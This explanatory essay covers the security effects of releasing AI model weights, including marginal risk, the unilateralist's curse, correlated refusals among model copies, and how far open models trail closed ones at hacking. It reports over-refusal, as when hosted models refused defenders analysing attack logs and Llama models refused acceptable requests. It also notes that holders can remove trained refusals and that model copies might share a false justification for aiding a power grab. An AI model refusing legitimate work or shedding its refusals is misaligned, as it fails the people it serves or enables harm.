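# Who holds AI model weights and who can refuse misuse: the security effects of open release

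## What is handed over when model weights are released

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that make it work. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a training algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model can predict and then produce text. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer refuse particular uses, and people who study AI disagree about whether open release makes the world safer. Opponents fear that it helps fraudsters and would-be makers of biological weapons. Supporters answer that it also helps researchers and defenders, and that it prevents a few companies from controlling the technology.

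Anyone who downloads a model's weights receives a large file. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights). It takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running it is harder. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

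"Open-weight" is narrower than "open source", although companies and politicians often use the terms interchangeably. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and only the code needed to run them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The weights alone are enough to run or alter a model, but without the training data an adopter cannot fully check where the model came from or what went into it, which is a security problem of its own.

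### Holders and users

With hosted access, the provider keeps the model on its servers. People send requests through an app, or programs send them through a software interface (an API), and the provider runs the model and returns the answer. The provider can therefore log and filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether. These provider safeguards all depend on control of the servers.

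Someone who downloads a model's weights has a working copy and needs nobody's permission to use it. A holder is a person or body that has the weights, can run them, and so decides what the model is used for. A user is a customer with hosted access. The distinction depends on who controls the weights, not who owns the hardware, so a firm that rents cloud machines and loads Kimi K3 onto them is a holder. A company that downloads Kimi K3 and sells access to it is also a holder, and its customers are users, whom it can monitor and turn away. A thief who copied a closed model's weights would be a holder too, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

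Hosting companies therefore stay in business after an open release, and their number grows. Moonshot had a commercial reason to want other companies to host its model, since it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution on how publishing weights makes use of other companies' hardware.

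Training also gives most models a tendency to refuse harmful requests. This tendency is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too and can remove it with further training. The download does not include the safeguards that run on the provider's servers.

### Five properties that cut both ways

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart, all derived from the wide availability of their weights. The security debate usually starts from this list. Each property helps some people protect themselves and helps others do harm.

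Releasing weights most obviously broadens access to the model. A developer can set conditions on who may download it but can hardly enforce them. In March 2023, Meta meant LLaMA 1 for approved researchers, but copies soon spread beyond them. Broader access lets more people probe the model and report its flaws, including people no company would have hired or invited to do so. It also gives the same file to attackers whom a provider would have banned. Many people still lack the hardware or skill to use the weights. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Kimi K3 is downloadable but far from usable for anyone without a large cluster of chips.

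Someone who holds a model's weights can customise it more than most hosted services allow. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), prune parts of it, or store its numbers at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines. A bank's security team could fine-tune a copy on its own code without showing that code to anyone. Fine-tuning can also remove trained refusals. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed models have a similar weakness when the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, so the difference is partly one of degree, though the provider can still cancel the service.

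Anyone who runs a model locally, whether defender or attacker, can keep prompts and documents on their own premises. Defenders used this in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The response team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the hosted models it tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and the evidence stayed in-house. One incident cannot show how often hosted models refuse to help defenders.

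Releasing model weights differs from most product launches because the developer cannot recall them. The developer or a site like Hugging Face can take the file down, which puts off casual seekers, but existing copies remain and people can pass them on. The developer also cannot be sure that a fix will reach those copies, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for all its users at once. However, permanence helps defenders, who can build on a tool knowing that nobody can withdraw it. Providers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and a US national-security memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or altering mission systems on their own authority. A developer can postpone a release but not undo it, which is a reason for caution under uncertainty. That reason is limited, because attacks that the model would have helped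 to stop often do permanent damage too.

Once model weights are released, the developer cannot easily monitor how people use them. It may never learn that a fraud ring has adopted its model, and it has no account to close. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies specialising in hosting open models are a partial exception, because they know which model they are running and could agree with its developer to watch for abuse. The benefit of weak monitoring is that no single company accumulates a record of everyone's queries, and a security team's queries may list its own unpatched weaknesses.

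The paper dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model. The five properties it describes still apply because they follow from having a copy of the weights, regardless of what the model can do. Its conclusion that the evidence on misuse was too limited to support firm conclusions applies to the models and studies of that time.

### Who stands to gain

How much these properties matter depends on who downloads the weights. In a mathematical model of release decisions, Commey separates three groups that arguments about "bad actors" tend to treat as one.

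Sophisticated adversaries are state agencies and well-funded criminal groups that can get a comparable model in other ways. They might steal weights, buy hosted access through intermediaries, use a foreign release, or distil a hosted model by training their own on its answers. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and gain capability mainly when access is cheap and easy. A public release may do little for a foreign intelligence service but a great deal for opportunistic attackers, though the number of these attackers does not determine how much they can do with the model.

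Distributed defenders include the maintainers of software projects, and the firms and public bodies that protect their own systems, often on small budgets. Their strength lies partly in their variety, because they know code, languages and legal settings that a central security team would never reach. But access to a model protects nothing until somebody has tested and installed a fix, and many of these defenders lack the staff to do that quickly.

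Actors can move between these categories. A criminal group that has had a profitable year can buy its way from opportunistic to sophisticated, and falling prices move others in the same direction. The categories are still useful because anyone who uses them to predict harm or benefit from a release has to say whose behaviour will change.

### Marginal risk

Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw. If no equal model is available, every attacker who could not have built one gains that ability the same day. But if an equal model has been free to download for months, attackers already have the ability, and releasing the same model adds little risk.

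The model from the spring is a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives an actor adequate capability for the same task. Whether a model is a good substitute depends on both the task and the actor. It may be good for finding flaws but poor for carrying out a whole intrusion. A closed model that scores higher on every test is still not a substitute if its provider blocks the attacker's requests. The marginal risk of a release can therefore be low from a state agency and high from small-time criminals.

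Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, summarises in six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who would do what, and how.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
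5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A comparison of earlier studies on seven kinds of misuse with this list showed that most did not clearly assess the marginal risk. Studies that seemed to contradict each other had often covered different steps on the list.

When evaluators judge a release by comparison with earlier ones, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each acceptable by this comparison, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

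### Release choices since 2019

The first well-known attempt to manage a release shows that weakness on a small scale. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of malicious use, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It first released a version about 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, then larger versions in May and August. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

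OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model in November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, and conceded that motivated actors could replicate such models without a release. It also cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the August version 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. OpenAI was judging the marginal change from its own previous release. The increase from the May version, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large.

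| Model | Announced | Largest weights public | Wait | Available meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | Smaller versions |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | Same day | None | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | Same day | None | – |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Same day | None | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days | Hosted access |
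| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 23 October 2026 | By 5 November 2026 | Under two weeks | Hosted access |

DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. The company also released six smaller versions for people with less hardware. No American laboratory had any say in the release. Seven months later, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open weights since GPT-2. The larger version runs on a single high-end graphics chip.

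The wait for Kimi K3's weights was shorter than the GPT-2 delay and had a different purpose. Moonshot AI said it was settling technical details with the companies and volunteers who would run the model, while its own paying customers used it from the start. Recent developers who have taken precautions against misuse have done so before publication. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful ends to see how dangerous a hostile holder could make it, and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from that model's training data. Such precautions matter more now that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only months.

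The choice of what to release can affect both who gains a capability they could not otherwise get and who can still refuse misuse. A release that adds almost nothing to what attackers can do may still leave thousands of holders, instead of one company, to decide whether to allow a harmful request.

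## When more holders mean more misuse and when they mean more refusals

Whether thousands of holders are more dangerous than one depends on how many of them a particular harm requires. One person with a copy can run a fraud campaign, or perhaps design a pathogen if the model knows enough biology. These one-holder harms become more likely as the number of holders grows. An all-must-agree harm needs several parties to cooperate, so any one of them can block it. Coups have traditionally needed this kind of cooperation from soldiers and officials. Such a harm becomes less likely as the number of parties who must agree to it grows.

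### The arithmetic

Suppose n holders each misuse a model with probability p over some period, independently of one another. Each refrains with probability 1 − p, so all refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, this chance is about 1% with 10 holders, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000.

If a harm needs k holders to agree, and each independently agrees with probability p, the chance that they all agree is pᵏ. If five holders would each agree half the time, all five would agree about 3% of the time.

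These numbers are illustrative, and real holders differ in how likely they are to misuse the model. Someone with a 50% chance of misusing it adds as much risk as roughly 700 people with a 0.1% chance each, so the number of downloads is a poor measure of danger. The chance of at least one misuse is a suitable measure for an engineered pandemic, where a single event is a catastrophe. For fraud, which is already common, the expected number of extra frauds is more useful. With 10,000 holders and p at 0.001, that number is 10, minus any frauds the same people would have committed using a substitute for the model.

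### The unilateralist's curse

The number of holders matters even when none of them is malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. One of its historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought it harmless, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

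In their model, each agent wants to act only if the true value of the action, V, is positive. Each agent sees only V plus a random error, and acts if that sum is positive. When V is negative, an agent acts by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. The chance that at least one of n agents makes this mistake is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, a lone agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

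In this model, the most optimistic member decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. This happens even though no member is selfish, each member's estimate is unbiased, and the group's average estimate improves as the group grows.

The decision to publish weights has the same structure. If nine of ten developers with comparable models withhold them, the tenth can still publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes one company withholding a model on safety grounds while another released a functionally similar, even more capable system with few constraints. Developers also have motives that this theoretical model leaves out. Some want customers, and Mistral AI, the leading French developer, presents its open models as a contribution to national sovereignty. Such motives make a mistaken release more likely than honest error alone would.

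Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They could pool their evidence, take a vote, defer to an existing institution, or each demand a better case before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, an agent should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. On this reasoning, a developer who is alone in wanting to publish would treat the others' restraint as evidence against publishing.

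American microbiologists set a precedent for collective restraint in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next year settled on guidelines. A similar agreement is harder for AI developers because they are spread over several countries. National law can bind the developers in one country, but the rules of the most permissive country then determine which models are released.

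Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite error. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides whether it happens, as when a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. Requiring every laboratory to consent to each release would block some dangerous releases, but also some that would have helped defenders.

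Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how often it matters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argued that institutions often already limit the damage. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new malaria drug does little harm, because later trials are meant to catch the mistake. He thought the curse was most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a problem for all agents, even rational ones. Bostrom and colleagues agree that fully rational agents could avoid it, but doing so requires a rough idea of how many others could act, and people are poor at such calculations.

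Another objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm overall, perhaps because people used to defer too much to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

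Armstrong's test seems right for model releases. If a model adds little to what people can already download, a mistaken release does little harm and later corrections may be enough. The curse matters most when a release would add a large and dangerous capability, because the release can't be reversed later.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), does not assume that everyone means well. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but a large enough population includes a few people who do, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and some of them are willing to die for it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

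Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Three features of the present world create the danger: states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably settle conflicts between states, and people's motives vary widely.

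Reducing the number of would-be destroyers helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example of 10,000 holders, halving p from 0.001 to 0.0005 still leaves the chance of at least one misuse above 99%. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk from a destructive technology by only 5% or 10%, because we do not know whether disaster would take one willing person or thousands. Halving the number prevents disaster only in the narrow range of cases where it leaves too few people to cause one.

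Controlling access can limit misuse. Bostrom, for example, proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories need not own the machines. Hosted access similarly lets people use an AI model without holding its weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to open weights. It recognises their benefits, including for safety research, but calls it irresponsible to release the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Its example is a model with expert knowledge of viruses, which could let people without that expertise engineer a biological weapon.

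Limiting the number of holders does not remove one danger Bostrom describes, in which a few states could each win a nuclear war by striking first and so each has a strong reason to attack. If two holders each have a 50% chance of misusing a technology, the chance that at least one does is 75%, compared with about 10% for 100 holders at 0.1% each. Keeping the weights in few hands therefore works against a rare motive, such as the wish to cause a pandemic, but works badly against one that most holders share, such as fear of a rival.

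Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance. That warning has some weight, because Bostrom's general remedy includes surveillance close enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack, and he says almost nothing about its drawbacks. Bostrom's argument is strongest as a conditional. If a model would let one ordinary person kill millions, then good behaviour by nearly all of its holders is not enough. Testing is needed to find out whether a given model would do this.

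### Copies share their refusals and flaws

The formulas so far assume that holders decide independently. This is a fair first approximation for the people who hold the weights, although a war or a newly published way of removing trained refusals could influence many of them at once. It is a poor approximation for the models themselves, because every unmodified copy has the same trained refusals, and a prompt that defeats them on one copy will usually defeat them on the others.

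Successive versions of a model tend to refuse in similar ways. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared families of models on ToxiGen, a test built around toxic language. Meta's Llama models almost never produced unsafe text, but a Llama 2 model refused 6.62% of acceptable requests and a Llama 3.1 model refused 8.61%. Alibaba's Qwen models rarely refused acceptable requests in any generation tested. A survey of five Llama versions would therefore mostly reflect Meta's training choices.

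Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another, with the results scored by fixed rules. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Both failed on 36.3% of all tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this correlation but did not eliminate it, and choosing that model from another company made no further significant difference. The experiment measured failure to follow rules in a task, not refusal of misuse, but it shows that a second copy adds little as a check on the first.

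Different models can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across more than 350 models, the figure was about 60%, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Part of that agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unconnected models will agree more often than chance predicts if both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones. How much of the agreement counts as excessive depends on the baseline chosen for comparison.

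Adding more agents cannot make up for correlated errors. Suppose m agents estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. A formula in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) implies that together they provide as much information as m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent agents. As m grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand agents provide slightly less information than two independent ones.

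Shared decisions have opposite effects on harms that one holder can cause alone and harms that require every holder to agree. The table gives three illustrative cases. In the middle case, a single shared decision determines what everyone does half the time, and each party decides alone the other half.

| Chance that the harm occurs | Always independent | Shared decision half the time | Always shared |
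|---|---|---|---|
| One-holder harm (10,000 holders, 0.1% each) | Over 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| All-must-agree harm (5 parties, 50% each) | 3% | 27% | 50% |

The lower risk in the top row offers little reassurance after an open release, because a holder who wants to misuse the model can remove its trained refusals. The outcome then depends on the holder's own motives, which vary. The bottom row is more worrying because shared decisions remove most of the protection that comes from needing several parties to agree.

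Anthropic discusses this kind of harm in the constitution it wrote to guide its Claude models. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and AI could do the work of those who might have refused. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" such a project requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic itself asks. But a thousand copies of Claude in official posts would not provide the same check as a thousand officials with separate consciences, because if one copy accepted a false justification, the others would probably accept it too.

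Open weights can reduce this uniformity. Kapoor and colleagues argue that holders who customise a model may end up with more varied behaviour than customers who all depend on the same hosted one. They compare dependence on one model to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which exposed computers around the world because so many had processors from the same few designers. The benefit depends on holders making changes. If most run the published file as it is, there are fewer independent judgements than organisations using the model.

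### Why copying gives nobody a veto

Each copy of a model's weights works without the others, so by default one willing holder can be enough to cause harm. A holder can refuse to use its own copy for an attack, and a hosting company can turn away its own customers, but neither can stop other holders. If 9,999 out of 10,000 holders refuse to help with a fraud, the remaining one can still go ahead.

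Supporters of open release rightly say that it spreads power. Kapoor and colleagues count this as a benefit because more people can decide what a model should and should not do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides alone. But each holder controls only their own copy. A hospital or a newspaper can avoid a provider's mistaken refusals, but it cannot control what a criminal does with another copy of the model.

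Until a developer publishes a model's weights, its refusal to release them constrains everyone who has no substitute. No single holder can do that by refusing after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because release is irreversible, everything a developer does beforehand matters more.

### What would create a veto

Several parties could share control of a model if each held a different part of its weights, as Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*. To answer a request, one party runs its layers and sends the result to the next. If any party stops, the model produces nothing, so each must consent to every use. Cryptography can do the same with stronger guarantees, but the researchers ruled it out for training large networks because one method required more than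 a thousand times as much computation and another at least 24 times as much.

The security of splitting a model depends on how hard the missing part is to replace. Martic and colleagues tested this by erasing one layer of a trained network and measuring how much retraining was needed to restore its performance, as a fraction of the original training. The difficulty depended mainly on which layer was missing and its type, and much less on its number of weights. Networks with shortcut connections between layers, which today's language models also have, were easier to repair than those without. The researchers tested image classifiers and game-playing programs, and cautioned that there are probably faster ways to rebuild the missing part.

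*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an attempt to close that gap with a model whose parts change continually in step with one another, so parts collected at different times do not fit together. In tests on models with billions of weights, the changes did not affect performance. The researchers estimate that rebuilding a complete model would cost about as much as training it from scratch.

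Preventing participants from leaving with a copy of a model does not by itself give each of them a veto over its use. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes granting the right to use such a model according to how much computing each participant contributed, which is closer to owning shares than to requiring unanimous consent. In addition, a participant could block a use only if nobody else had a copy of its part of the model.

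Specialised hardware might enforce joint consent instead, by running the model in a sealed part of a chip that obeys agreed rules. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called this use hypothetical, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that full chip-level control is still unavailable for most hardware. Any of these schemes would have to replace ordinary open release, because none can restore joint control once the complete weights are public.

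Rival holders don't share control, so an attacker doesn't need their consent, but they may still be able to defeat the attack. If each of m rivals independently stops an attack with probability q, the attack succeeds with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. With five rivals and q at one half, the probability is about 3%.

Each new rival is also a possible attacker, so adding holders can increase the number of successful attacks before reducing it. Suppose each of n holders attacks with probability p, and each of the others independently stops a given attack with probability q. The expected number of successful attacks is then n × p × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which rises until n reaches about 1/q and then falls. If q is 1%, successful attacks peak at around 100 holders, at 37 times the level with one holder, and drop back below that level only after about 650.

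The eventual fall requires every holder to be able to detect and stop every other holder's attacks. Holders are far from able to do this when the attack is fraud against a stranger, and even less able when it is a pathogen already spreading. The fall also requires holders to fail independently, but those who defend themselves with copies of one model will tend to miss the same attacks. Commey likewise expects extra maintainers to add protection that more copies of one defensive routine would not.

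## Whom withholding delays, and for how long

Keeping a model's weights private delays only people who cannot get a comparable model another way. These include both attackers and defenders, and the defenders may well wait longer. Commey formalized this concern in a mathematical model of the search for substitutes, gave an exact condition under which withholding leaves attackers with more access than defenders, and identified the facts needed to check whether that condition holds.

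### The search for a substitute

Suppose a laboratory withholds the weights of a model that is useful for both attack and defence. A sophisticated adversary can try to steal the weights, imitate the hosted model or buy resold access, or it can wait for a foreign release. Defenders can also wait for a foreign release, and some can pay for hosted access. But a hospital's security team will not steal weights, and it may have no legal way to buy resold access.

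In the model, the time each group waits for an adequate substitute is random. Sophisticated adversaries find one at a rate of λS per year and distributed defenders at a rate of λD. The rates are constant, so a group that has searched for two years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that has just begun. The average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's baseline, λS is 0.95 and λD is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

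An adversary needs only one route to work, so the rates of independent routes add up. Good security at one laboratory therefore causes only a limited delay for an adversary with several other options. For example, an adversary's rate of 0.95 per year might consist of 0.2 for theft, 0.3 for imitation, 0.25 for resold access and 0.2 for foreign releases. If a laboratory made theft impossible, the total would fall to 0.75, and the average wait would grow from 13 months to 16.

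The rates differ because actors put different amounts of effort into the search. In Commey's account, each actor adds effort until the extra access is no longer worth the extra effort. Those who value the model highly, or who can search efficiently, therefore have higher rates. A state intelligence agency fits that description better than a volunteer who maintains a software library.

### Who has access for longer

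One way to compare the groups is to add up the time each spends with a substitute, counting later time for less. With a discount rate of ρ, a moment t years from now has a weight of e^(−ρt). An actor who obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it has total discounted access of e^(−ρT)/ρ, the sum of all the weights from T onwards. T is random, and when the rate is constant the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). Expected discounted access is therefore:

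A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Because λ/(λ + ρ) grows with λ, sophisticated adversaries have more discounted access than defenders under restriction exactly when λS > λD. Commey calls this result access inversion.

The baseline uses a discount rate of 0.35, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. Under restriction, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders have 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86. Withholding the model therefore reduces defenders' access by 0.95 discounted years and adversaries' by 0.77.

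Despite those figures, withholding may still be the better choice, because keeping a dangerous tool from adversaries for 0.77 years may benefit the public more than keeping a defensive one from defenders for 0.95 years would harm it. The result also leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have few ways to find a substitute.

### What release adds by a given date

Someone deciding on a release usually has a date in mind and wants to know whose abilities will have grown most by then. After t years of restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to anyone who has it, immediate release adds nothing for those who would have found a substitute by then and q for those who would not. On average it adds:

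q · e^(−λt)

The table shows the results of applying this formula to the baseline rates, assuming that the model is equally useful to everyone and that opportunistic attackers have no substitute for it.

| Time after release | Sophisticated adversaries | Distributed defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62q | 0.70q | q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | q |
| 3 years | 0.06q | 0.12q | q |

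At every date, defenders gain more from release than sophisticated adversaries do, but opportunistic attackers gain the most. Supporters of release therefore cannot rely only on the comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries.

Commey weights each group's gain by the good or harm the group does with a unit of capability, and adds a term for irreversible losses. If a unit does as much harm in any attacker's hands as it does good in a defender's, then after one year release has added 0.50q of protection and 1.39q of harm. With the other values unchanged and no irreversible losses, the two would be equal if opportunistic attackers did only about a ninth as much harm per unit as assumed here. That is possible, since a novice with a strong model may still lack targets, hardware or patience. But it has to be argued for each kind of misuse, because fraud requires much less of all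 three than an attack on a power grid.

The model may also be more useful to one side. In Commey's baseline, the uplift is 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more for adversaries over the first seven months and more for defenders after that. Two people who accept every number in the baseline could therefore disagree about who gains if they are considering different time periods.

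Different rates can reverse the result. In one of Commey's counterexamples, λS is 0.2, λD is 1.5 and the model is equally useful to both groups. After a year, release has added 0.82q for adversaries, 3.7 times the 0.22q it has added for defenders. Something like this could happen if a laboratory guarded its weights well, policed resellers and admitted defenders to its hosted service within weeks. In another counterexample, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, at a rate of 2 against 0.5, but they still gain slightly more from release, 0.68 against 0.61, because the model is five times as useful to them.

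At the other extreme, a hostile state may already have an adequate substitute. Withholding the weights then deprives defenders of a tool without hindering that state. The only remaining reasons to withhold them are to prevent misuse by other attackers and to avoid irreversible losses.

Commey assumed all of these rates and labels them illustrative. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated adversaries take to obtain an adequate substitute, or how long defenders take to obtain one they may legally use. Commey also assumes that the groups' searches are independent, which suits theft and resold access but not foreign releases. When a foreign laboratory publishes an equal model, every group can download it on the same day, including the opportunistic attackers whose rate is zero in the table. If foreign releases are the main route, withholding delays everyone until roughly the same date, and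 adversaries have an advantage only if they find another route sooner. In that case, the gap between open and closed models is the most useful thing to measure.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. A technically minded novice could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models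 from four months earlier at all levels of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

The second test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One range takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model that was released seven months before V4-Pro. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected company's network.

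Together, the tests give a lag of four to seven months. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Commey points out that those earlier tests were internal and that UK AISI published no breakdown by model, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the gap has narrowed.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress for the money. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Low prices matter most to opportunistic attackers, but these figures exclude skilled labour and the work of getting access to a target.

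Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. It combines the results of several hacking tests into one index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on that index, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives its score as 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157 and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162, while the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

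The lag is shorter for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each open model's weights became public with the release date of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a broad index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

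UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at hacking three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi's weights came out in November. UK AISI concluded that the gap between closed and openly available models had broadly held since July, while the openly available models had become more capable. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

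| Estimate (2026) | What the models did | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Several hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
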